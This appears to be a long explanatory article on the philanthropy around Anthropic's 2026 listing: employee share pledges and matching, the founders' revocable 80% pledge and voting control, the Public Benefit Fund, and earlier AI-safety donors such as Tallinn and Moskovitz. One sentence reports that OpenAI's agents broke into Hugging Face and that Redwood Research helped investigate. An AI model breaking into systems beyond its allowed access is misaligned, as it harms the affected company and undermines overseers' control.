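The lock-up on most employees' shares lasts up to 180 days, with early releases of 10% and then 35%, and the two sets of terms differ in how soon employees can donate all the shares they pledged. If an employee on the old terms has 1,000 vested shares, has pledged 500 and is eligible for the early releases, she could give 100 shares on the first day of trading and 350 in early 2027, but would have to wait until spring to give the last 50. An equally eligible colleague on the newer terms, with the same number of vested shares and 250 pledged, could give 100 on the first day and the other 150 in early 2027.

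Few people are likely to give that quickly, because sales count toward the same limit. Many employees have waited years to sell their shares, and they may want to buy a house or pay a tax bill before they donate anything. Someone who sells her full 10% on the first day cannot donate any shares until the next release.

### How much has left employees' hands

Employees have already transferred some shares, and the expense Anthropic recorded for the August 2026 donations indicates roughly how many. Anthropic met its matching obligation in October by handing over about 28 million Class N shares, according to Protos.

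The August donors gave about 9.3 million shares of their own if all were on the 3-to-1 terms, or 28 million if all were on the 1-to-1 terms. Anthropic's board valued the shares at about $71.43 each at the end of September, so the employees' gifts were worth between $670 million and $2 billion. The lower end of that range is more likely, because people who joined before May 2024 have had more time to vest shares. If the mix of terms was the same as in all the pledges, employees gave about 12 million shares, worth $880 million.

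| Stage | Employees' own shares | Anthropic's matching shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by 30 September 2026 | About 242 million (estimate) | More than 550 million reserved |
| Donated in August 2026, matched in October | Between 9 million and 28 million (inferred) | About 28 million |
| Reached working charities | Unknown | Unknown |

The August gifts may already be part of the pledged totals, so adding the rows could count them twice. The 28 million matching shares are only about 5% of the number Anthropic had reserved. They show that the company does match donations, and that it took about two months to do so on that occasion, but not whether employees who made large pledges will fulfill them.

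It is also unclear how much of the August money has left donor-advised funds. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, told the Associated Press that he expects people who work in AI to give more quickly than earlier donors because they can already see the technology's effects. He may be right, but his company benefits when they open accounts. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, was more cautious, saying that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step".

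In November, Anthropic itself pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 has already gone to four charities, including a food bank and a winter shelter, Canelakes reports. This company gift was separate from employees' donations, so it isn't evidence of how quickly employees will make grants.

### What other companies offer

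OpenAI has let staff donate equity only in occasional rounds, and it is not known to add shares of its own. An employee who donated 1,000 units in OpenAI's November 2025 round gave about $483,000 to charity. With a gift of the same value, charities would have received more than $1.9 million under Anthropic's older match and $966,000 under its newer one.

When Daffy launched a workplace giving service in 2023, it listed OpenAI among the first companies to use it. The service gives employees their own donor-advised funds and lets employers match donations or put money into the accounts. Daffy did not say in its announcement whether OpenAI did either.

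Staff at Google DeepMind can donate vested Alphabet shares without waiting for a round, but Alphabet does not appear to match share donations on anything like Anthropic's scale.

Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes donation terms as an important tool for attracting AI specialists and gives Anthropic's match as an example. The match is worth most to people who already intend to give a lot away, so it may have drawn unusually committed donors to the company. If so, the high participation rate partly reflects whom Anthropic hired, and a similar match at another company might persuade fewer people to give.

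## What the founders have promised and how binding it is

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, or about 1.35 billion. That is more than five times the number employees are estimated to have pledged. The founders can change their minds without legal consequence.

### From a passing remark to the S-1

The founders first mentioned the promise publicly in December 2024, in a video conversation about the company's history. One of them said they had all agreed without hesitation to "the 80% pledge thing" but did not explain it. In *anthropic leadership conversation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what this meant. A commenter, citing someone at Anthropic, replied that all the founders had committed 80% of their equity and had set it aside in some way but had not yet donated anything. The only earlier reference cited in the discussion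 was a remark by Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, about her pledge.

Dario Amodei made the promise explicit in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI, he wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of "our wealth". He was worried that AI would concentrate wealth so heavily that it would "break society". He noted that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at its height, before AI had had most of its economic effect (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

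Amodei concluded that wealthy people have an obligation to help. He criticised technology billionaires who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, and pointed out that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV, have saved tens of millions of lives. He wrote that those leading AI's economic boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", a passage quoted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*.

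These reasons concern inequality more than AI safety. The founders have not reserved any of the 80% for safety research, so not all of the pledge can be counted as future funding for AI safety. In a May 2026 interview, Daniela Amodei said she expected the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing AI's benefits around the world, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. KSL reports that the Treasury secretary said at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

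Anthropic repeated the promise in its S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026, saying that each founder had pledged 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Canelakes reports that Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and said they were not legally binding. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

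Amodei's essay covers all of the founders' wealth, while the S-1 covers only their Anthropic shares. The difference is small now, because most of their wealth is probably Anthropic stock, but it could grow if they sell shares and invest the money elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the founders count the roughly $280 million each received in the listing. If they do, 80% would be about $224 million each, or nearly $1.6 billion for all seven.

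Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in an S-1, which probably explains the careful wording. If a founder meant to give when Anthropic filed the S-1 and later changed his mind, that would not make the statement false. A charity would also struggle to enforce the pledge in court, because the founders have not promised anything to any particular charity.

### Why the estimates range from $80 billion to $112 billion

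The widely reported estimates of the pledge's value differ because they use different share prices. Sataua counts roughly 1.69 billion founder shares and, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, values them at $99.3 billion. This implies a price of about $58.76 a share. Eighty percent of the total is:

0.8 × 1.69 billion × $58.76 = $79.4 billion

The Associated Press used the $83 offer price instead:

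0.8 × 1.69 billion × $83 = $112.2 billion

The table shows the same calculation at other prices. The January figure instead uses Forbes' estimate of each founder's wealth at the time, $3.7 billion.

| Date and basis | Price per share | Value of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Forbes' wealth estimates | n/a | $20.7 billion |
| October 2026, last private round | About $58.76 | $79.4 billion |
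| 18 November 2026, offer price | $83.00 | $112.2 billion |
| 19 November 2026, first trade | $111.50 | $150.7 billion |
| 27 November 2026, close | $91.88 | $124.2 billion |

The share count is slightly high. According to Financial Express, each founder's total includes about 2.2 million options, which cost money to exercise, and 640,000 restricted stock units. The options and units together make up a little over 1% of each holding. Daniela Amodei's figure also includes her husband's options and units.

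### What the founders can give before late 2027

Under their longer lock-up, the founders can transfer no more than 29% of their holdings before late 2027. A founder who gave all of that away would fulfill a little over a third of the pledge. If the founders make no large gifts before then, that would therefore be weak evidence of whether they intend to keep their word.

The founders have cash from the listing, which the lock-up does not cover. Lock-up agreements often let holders give shares to a charity that accepts the same restrictions. If the founders' agreement allows this, they could irrevocably give shares now, and the charities would wait until the lock-up ends to sell them.

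Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies (permanent rights to vote shares he does not own) over 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds. The shares were worth about $384 million at the offer price. Who donated them isn't public. If Amodei did, he has fulfilled a little over 2% of his pledge.

### Keeping control after giving the shares away

Founders often keep their shares because they would lose votes by selling or donating them. Anthropic's founders have largely removed this problem by separating control of the company from ownership of its shares.

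The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, which gives them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Financial Express explains that the share gives them no claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

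According to Sataua, a founder can remain in Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares (the ordinary voting shares) they held at the listing. That is nearly 5 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price. If all seven founders gave away 80% of their current shares, they would own about 2.5% of Anthropic's existing shares and still cast 50.1% of the votes. At the 2% minimum, they would have the same voting power with about 0.25% of the shares.

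The founders' control is limited by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders vote on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders could differ from those of investors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

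Under this arrangement, the founders could fulfil the pledge and keep almost all their formal power over Anthropic. That fits poorly with Amodei's view that AI's winners should give away their power as well as their wealth. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and the arrangement does protect the company from investors who might want to put profit ahead of safety. It also makes the pledge easier to keep, because the founders don't need to keep most of their shares to protect their influence.

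### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company planned to commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Canelakes reports that the S-1 shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.

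The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, but it doesn't have to. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, puts the baseline at the $83 offer price. The first addition could then come at $124.50 a share, when 2% of the fully diluted total would be worth about $42 billion. The next threshold would be $166 if Anthropic measures each rise from the original baseline, or $186.75 if it measures from the previous threshold. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether it would cap the fund's stake, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

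The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, not a 501(c)(3) charity. Anthropic says this lets it make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs. Because Anthropic owns the fund, shares put into it stay under the company's control until the fund sells them or gives them away. An LLC doesn't have to make the annual payouts that the law requires of private foundations, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for distributing the money.

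Anthropic has promised to keep the fund's shares out of lobbying and political giving. The promise does not cover its other money, and in 2026 it gave $40 million of that money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Accounts differ on whether the fund has committed any money yet. UA.News describes $200 million to study AI's impact on workers as the fund's first announced commitment. But Boston 25 News and Business Today reported in October that Anthropic had already committed the $200 million when it announced the fund, so the money probably came from elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's $150 million pledge in June for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, also predates the fund.

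Phil Buchanan, the president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but told the Associated Press that he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of "what's actually happening".

Adding the Public Benefit Fund to the founders' pledges would overstate insiders' generosity. All of Anthropic's shareholders, including outside investors, bear the cost of the shares the fund gives away. The founders own about a tenth of the fully diluted shares, so they bear about a tenth of that cost. The company also decides who receives the money. An employee can recommend a grant to a critic of Anthropic from her own donor-advised fund, but not from the Public Benefit Fund.

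### What other AI leaders have promised

Several leaders of other AI companies have signed the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give more than half of their wealth to charity during their lifetimes or in their wills. Like the Anthropic founders' promise, the pledge is morally but not legally binding. It collects no money, and each signatory chooses the recipients.

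Sam Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024 and wrote that they intended to support technology that helps create abundance. Altman had said that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and his fortune came largely from other investments, so at that point his pledge did not commit any OpenAI shares to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds a large stake in the company in its own right and is not an insider donor.

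Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also signed the pledge. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, went further and promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. They chose an LLC as their main vehicle, which let them make investments and political donations as well as charitable grants.

Musk, whose companies include the maker of the Grok models, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. According to press reports that Fore cites, the investor Peter Thiel later urged him to abandon it, arguing that Gates would otherwise give Musk's money to left-wing nonprofits. Thiel was wrong, since Gates has no say over other signatories' money. Still, one risk of a revocable promise is that a donor's friends can talk him out of it.

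A binding transfer prevents a donor from taking the money back, but he may still control where it goes and how quickly. Musk gave about $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to charity in 2021, and his foundation now has about $16 billion. The money has been slower to reach working charities. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the foundation fell $421 million short of its legal minimum payout in 2023. A foundation that falls short must make up the difference within a year or pay a penalty tax. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Musk spends about an hour a week on the foundation, and that most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit.

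### Whether Giving Pledge signatories follow through

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, compared estimates of signatories' wealth over time with public records of their giving. The study covered the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010.

Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. That is about 6.7% a year above inflation over 15 years, even after their giving. The institute found that only one living couple in the group, Laura and John Arnold, had fulfilled the pledge. Of 22 American signatories who had died, eight had given away at least half of their wealth, while alive or through their estates.

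The institute's researchers estimated that the original signatories had given about $206 billion, roughly 80% of it to private foundations. The foundations may still have had much of that money invested at the time.

The Giving Pledge organisation called the report misleading, saying it relied on incomplete data and left out some forms of giving. Living signatories can also reply that they have until death to keep their promise, which is a good answer, especially for those whose fortunes grew faster than they could responsibly give them away. It is a weaker defence of the 14 who died without meeting the institute's standard, though some of their estates may still have had gifts to make. The standard is also all-or-nothing, so someone who gave away 45% of a fortune counts as having failed.

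Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks AI donors may move faster because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

The Anthropic founders' pledge should be easier to keep than the Giving Pledge because they have promised a proportion of their shares, so a rising share price does not increase the number of shares they have to give. A Giving Pledge signatory whose fortune doubles has to give away twice as much money. At the offer price, each Anthropic founder would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%.

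It should also be easier to check. Since 2023, directors and senior officers of listed US companies have had to report gifts of shares within two business days. These reports will show at least some of the founders' transfers, but not what a foundation or donor-advised fund later does with the money.

### Binding the gift now or keeping discretion

If the founders gave away half of the shares they have promised and the price fell to $60, charity would receive about $41 billion, little more than a third of the $112 billion in the headlines. A charity that hires staff in expectation of the full amount is taking the risk that the share price falls or the founders give less than they promised.

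An early transfer would remove the risk that the founders change their minds as their values, political views or families' expectations shift over decades. Amodei's own warnings about AI are another reason to act early, because if AI could disrupt the economy within a few years, money that arrives in the 2040s may come too late to help.

Giving the shares away would also reduce the founders' personal financial interest in Anthropic's share price. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by KSL. This doesn't remove the conflict of interest entirely, because the nonprofit still has more to spend if the price rises.

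The case for keeping discretion is strongest for the choice of recipients. The founders have promised more shares than the 980 million that Anthropic sold in its record listing, and few organisations could spend that much money well at short notice. Selling the shares quickly could also push down the price and leave less for charity. Both are good reasons to spread grants and sales over many years.

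But neither requires the pledge to stay revocable. The founders could put the shares into donor-advised funds or foundations once the lock-up allows, then take years to choose the grants. They would mainly lose the freedom to spend on politics, since neither kind of organization can fund election campaigns and a private foundation generally cannot pay for lobbying. A founder who thinks new laws will do more for AI safety than research has a reason to keep some shares in his own name, but he could still make a binding gift of the rest.

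## How earlier technology fortunes paid for AI safety

Much of the early money for AI safety came from a few people who had made fortunes elsewhere in the technology industry. Like Anthropic's founders today, they had to decide how fast to give and who should choose the grants. Several also bought shares in AI companies while funding groups that wanted to restrain those companies.

| Donor | Source of the fortune | Main gifts to AI safety | Stake in a frontier AI company |
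|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX | $10 million pledge to the Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Founded xAI in 2023 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, then start-ups and cryptocurrency | Survival and Flourishing Fund, from 2019 | DeepMind until 2014, Anthropic since 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Anthropic since 2021, through a nonprofit since 2025 |
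| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2021 | None known |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX | FTX Future Fund, 2022 | FTX owned Anthropic shares from 2022 to 2024 |

### Two gifts to the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn and four others had founded the year before to reduce catastrophic risks from technology. Few academics worked on AI safety then, and the institute used the money to attract more of them to the field. It held an open competition, asked outside experts to review the proposals, and in July 2015 awarded about $7 million to 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy supplied about $1.2 million of that $7 million.

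The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Other teams studied how AI systems could learn what people want by observing them, or explain their own decisions. In 2018 a second round gave about $2 million to ten more projects. The two rounds account for nearly $8 million of Musk's pledge.

Musk had already warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, saying he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Five months after the first grants, he helped found OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. That same month he incorporated xAI, which trains such systems. He has since competed directly with the companies he criticises, which gives listeners a reason to discount his criticism even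 when it is right.

Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, made a much larger gift from cryptocurrency he had not asked for. The creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him about half of all its tokens, apparently for publicity. In May 2021 he gave away a large part of them, some to the Future of Life Institute and some to a Covid relief fund in India.

The institute recorded its share at about $665 million, based on the market price when the tokens arrived. That was more than 60 times what Musk had pledged. The institute probably received less when it sold the tokens, because the market for Shiba Inu was thin and the price fell sharply as news of Buterin's transfers spread. If Buterin had waited a few months, or if the institute had been slow to sell, the gift could have been worth a small fraction of the recorded value.

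The institute used the money to start a $25 million grants programme and pay for doctoral fellowships in AI safety, among other things. Buterin did not choose the individual grants. He has written at length about AI risk under his own name, and in January 2025 he discussed how governments could sharply cut the world's computing power for a year or two in an emergency. He has no known stake in a frontier AI company, so he had less to lose from such a measure than the other donors who were still giving.

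### How Tallinn's money reaches its recipients

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped write the software for Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. He was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as he told Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. MIRI was one of the first organisations to study how to keep a superintelligent AI under control. In 2020 Tallinn estimated a one-in-six chance that humanity would not survive the century, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

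Since 2019 he has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with about $2 million. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it evaluates applications and advises donors, who pay the recipients, often through donor-advised funds.

Under its allocation method, the S-Process, several evaluators read the applications. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually falls, because a group's first $100,000 might pay for its only researcher and its tenth $100,000 for something less urgent. Software then uses the curves to allocate each dollar to the applicant for whom it would do the most good at that point.

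In a simplified example, an evaluator has $300,000 to divide between groups A and B. She values the first dollar for A at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $500,000. She values the first dollar for B at 6 points, falling to zero at $300,000. If a and b are the grants in thousands of dollars, the next dollar is worth:

For A: 10 − a/50

For B: 6 − b/50

The first $200,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 6 points. The two groups split the last $100,000 equally, so A gets $250,000 in total and B gets $50,000. At that point, another dollar would be worth 5 points to either group.

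Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much he values letting each of them direct his money. The evaluators adjust their curves as they discuss the applications with each other. In 2025, Tallinn could make some final changes to the amounts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

The evaluators don't decide by majority vote, so a few enthusiasts can fund a group that the others would turn down. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, in three tracks called Main, Fairness and Freedom. The six in the Main Track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the three in the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. Two of the Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. They presumably stood aside from that decision, which may partly explain the low figure. Their presence also shows how small the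 field is, since the people best qualified to judge applications often work for an applicant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds have grown considerably, though not steadily. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the figures up to 2024, and those for recent years include money the fund had not yet paid out when it announced them.

| Year | Total for the year's grant rounds |
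|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 (main round only) | $63.6 million |

Of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in 2025, recipients had already received about $6.2 million as early grants, and another $18.5 million was awaiting payment. The remaining $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. MIRI had to find outside donors to collect $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000.

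Tallinn wanted recipients to depend less on him. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), he called the fund's money "ridiculously contested" and said he hoped to encourage applicants to raise funds more widely. The fund also publicly lists the grants its evaluators would have made with more money, so that other donors can fund them.

### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and invested again in 2022. He invested about $60 million in total through his investment company, Metaplanet, according to Forbes estimates reported by CzechCrunch. The stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price in November 2026, about 260 times what he paid. In 2024 the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev had valued his whole fortune at €474 million, according to its article *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025).

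People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he saw it as support for a company that put safety first, and did not expect it to make much money. He had taken the same approach with DeepMind, where he was an early investor and sat on the board. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning money from investors with no interest in safety.

By 2023 Tallinn thought this strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign the letter calling for a pause, and he criticised people who worried about AI in private but avoided acting in public. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. In the same interview, Tallinn described Anthropic as the most safety-conscious of the leading companies.

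Other people worried about AI have asked him why he invests in it. He answered in a forum discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, summing up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal would not have stopped Anthropic. He can also give more when he is richer, and because AI shares should rise if the technology advances quickly, he would have the most to give when safety work is most urgent.

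The last argument treats the shares as insurance that pays out when the danger grows, which helps only if the money arrives in time. Tallinn conceded that he could not easily sell private shares, and that his policy works badly if dangerous AI is only a few years away. The lock-up still prevents him from selling most of his Anthropic shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2026 main round, which Moskovitz helped fund, equals about 0.4% of the value of Tallinn's stake at the offer price.

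Tallinn's claim that Anthropic would have found the money anyway is plausible, since other companies started by former OpenAI staff raised large sums from ordinary venture capital firms. But it doesn't account for how his name may have helped the company. One participant in the discussion argued that backing from people known for their concern about safety made it easier for Anthropic to get started. Tallinn acknowledged that this may have helped with early recruitment, but he was not sure.

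Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he feared becoming biased in its favour "in my thoughts and speech". Another participant warned Tallinn that owning shares can make it socially harder to criticise a company later.

Tallinn's record doesn't settle whether they were right. He publicly criticised companies in which he owned shares, but nobody knows whether he would have been harsher if he had owned none. He has also paid for scrutiny of AI companies. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $371,000 of his money for AI Lab Watch, which tracked how well the companies kept their safety commitments, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers in the industry. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier AI companies that let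 independently supervised experts from rival companies inspect their security.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz helped start Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg, his college roommate, in 2004. Tuna, a journalist, left her job in 2010 to work out how to give most of their fortune away. They soon set up a foundation, Good Ventures. Instead of hiring a large staff, they worked with GiveWell, a charity that looks for cost-effective ways to save lives, Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

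Its staff choose the grants. They first pick causes by asking how serious a problem is, how little money others spend on it and how much a donor could achieve. Specialists in each cause then investigate possible recipients. A few employees therefore have great influence over fields with few other funders. Tallinn's method, by contrast, deliberately divides the choice among outside evaluators who change from round to round.

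The couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, including more than $600 million that year, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away their $20* (2025). Coefficient Giving had given $7 billion, mostly the couple's money, and expected to give about $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The organization has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press. These totals probably differ because some include other donors' money or grants that recipients have not yet received.

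AI safety has received a minority of the money. By the time of a Chronicle of Philanthropy article, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $580 million on it, mainly to build a field of researchers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might resist it, runs on a $36 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

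In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. The grant gave Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board until 2021, from which he could press for safety, but it also helped to build a company that many of Open Philanthropy's later grantees would criticise. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, also advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic's first large round, according to a post quoted in the forum discussion in which Tallinn defended his own investment. By early 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic.

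Moskovitz has been less critical in public than Tallinn. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but so did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The couple transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, after owning them for about four years. Forbes valued the shares at $500 million that November and later estimated that they made up as much as 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.8% would be worth about $12 billion. If Forbes's estimate is roughly right, the nonprofit may now hold more than the couple had given away up to 2025.

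The public record doesn't show which nonprofit owns the shares. Moskovitz said they were "entirely in our foundation". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said they had not gone to Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't mention Anthropic, but it groups private investments into broad categories, so Good Ventures could still own the shares.

Because of this secrecy, groups that criticise Anthropic and receive grants from Coefficient Giving cannot tell whether their grants come from Anthropic shares, or who decides when to sell the shares. The same uncertainty contributed to a dispute in September 2026 over the funding of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the unnamed nonprofit that holds the shares identified itself and published a plan for selling them, it would answer at least some of these questions.

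### Bankman-Fried and the grants that had to go back

Bankman-Fried made his fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said he had gone into finance to earn money for charity. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety.

The fund approved grants unusually quickly. It accepted applications from anyone and gave more than a hundred people their own budgets, from which they could recommend grants with little review. Its staff also looked for large projects to fund. By the end of June it had approved more than 250 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September the total was about $160 million. The fund still hadn't paid out some of that money when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX in November.

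FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Researchers who had left jobs or signed leases relying on those grants had to look for other funders at once. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Groups that had already received their money also risked having to return it. Under US law, a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was insolvent when it made them and got nothing of similar value in return. A charitable gift easily fits that description, even if the charity knew nothing of the fraud and has already spent the money on salaries.

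Effective Ventures, then the parent of several effective altruist organisations, agreed in a settlement with FTX's estate to pay back about $26.8 million, equal to everything its US and UK charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The Alignment Research Center, which was studying how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, chose to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers.

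FTX also owned a large part of Anthropic, having invested $500 million in 2022 for shares without voting rights. FTX's estate sold the shares in 2024 to help repay customers. The first sale raised $884 million (Fortune, 2025), and the total came to about $1.3 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. The same shares would have been worth about $37 billion at Anthropic's listing price.

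That $37 billion is hard to count as money lost to AI safety, because the shares belonged to a company that owed its customers billions of dollars, and prosecutors said that customers' deposits had paid for them. Even if FTX had survived, Bankman-Fried would have had to choose to give the gains away.

Anthropic insiders are unlikely to expose charities to the same legal risk. A claim like the FTX estate's requires the donor to have been insolvent or to have intended to cheat creditors, and an employee who gives away shares she earned normally meets neither condition. But a charity can still lose a grant that she has promised but not yet paid. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* observes that organisations that might receive Anthropic money remain very aware of FTX.

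### A field with few donors

AI safety groups had few other sources of funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants, but it temporarily paused most new commitments in the area and raised its standard for later ones. The couple's fortune had also shrunk. Meta's shares had lost about three-quarters of their value in just over a year, and Open Philanthropy had already cut its planned 2022 support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million.

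Separate grant programmes can depend on the same donor. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran funding rounds at the same time with different evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund disclosed that Tallinn was the largest donor to both. A group that one programme rejected could still persuade the other's evaluators, but if Tallinn had stopped giving, both programmes would have lost their main source of money.

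Having several large donors can still protect a group when one of them dislikes its views. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, Tallinn was the only funder listed for METR, the Center for AI Safety and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. He and Moskovitz both funded PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and their recommendations for it totaled about $1.5 million.

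Tallinn found a partial answer to the problem of volatile fortunes. In 2020 he promised to fund grants each year for five years worth at least 20,000 times the lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency, in that year. Ether's lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so he owed:

20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million

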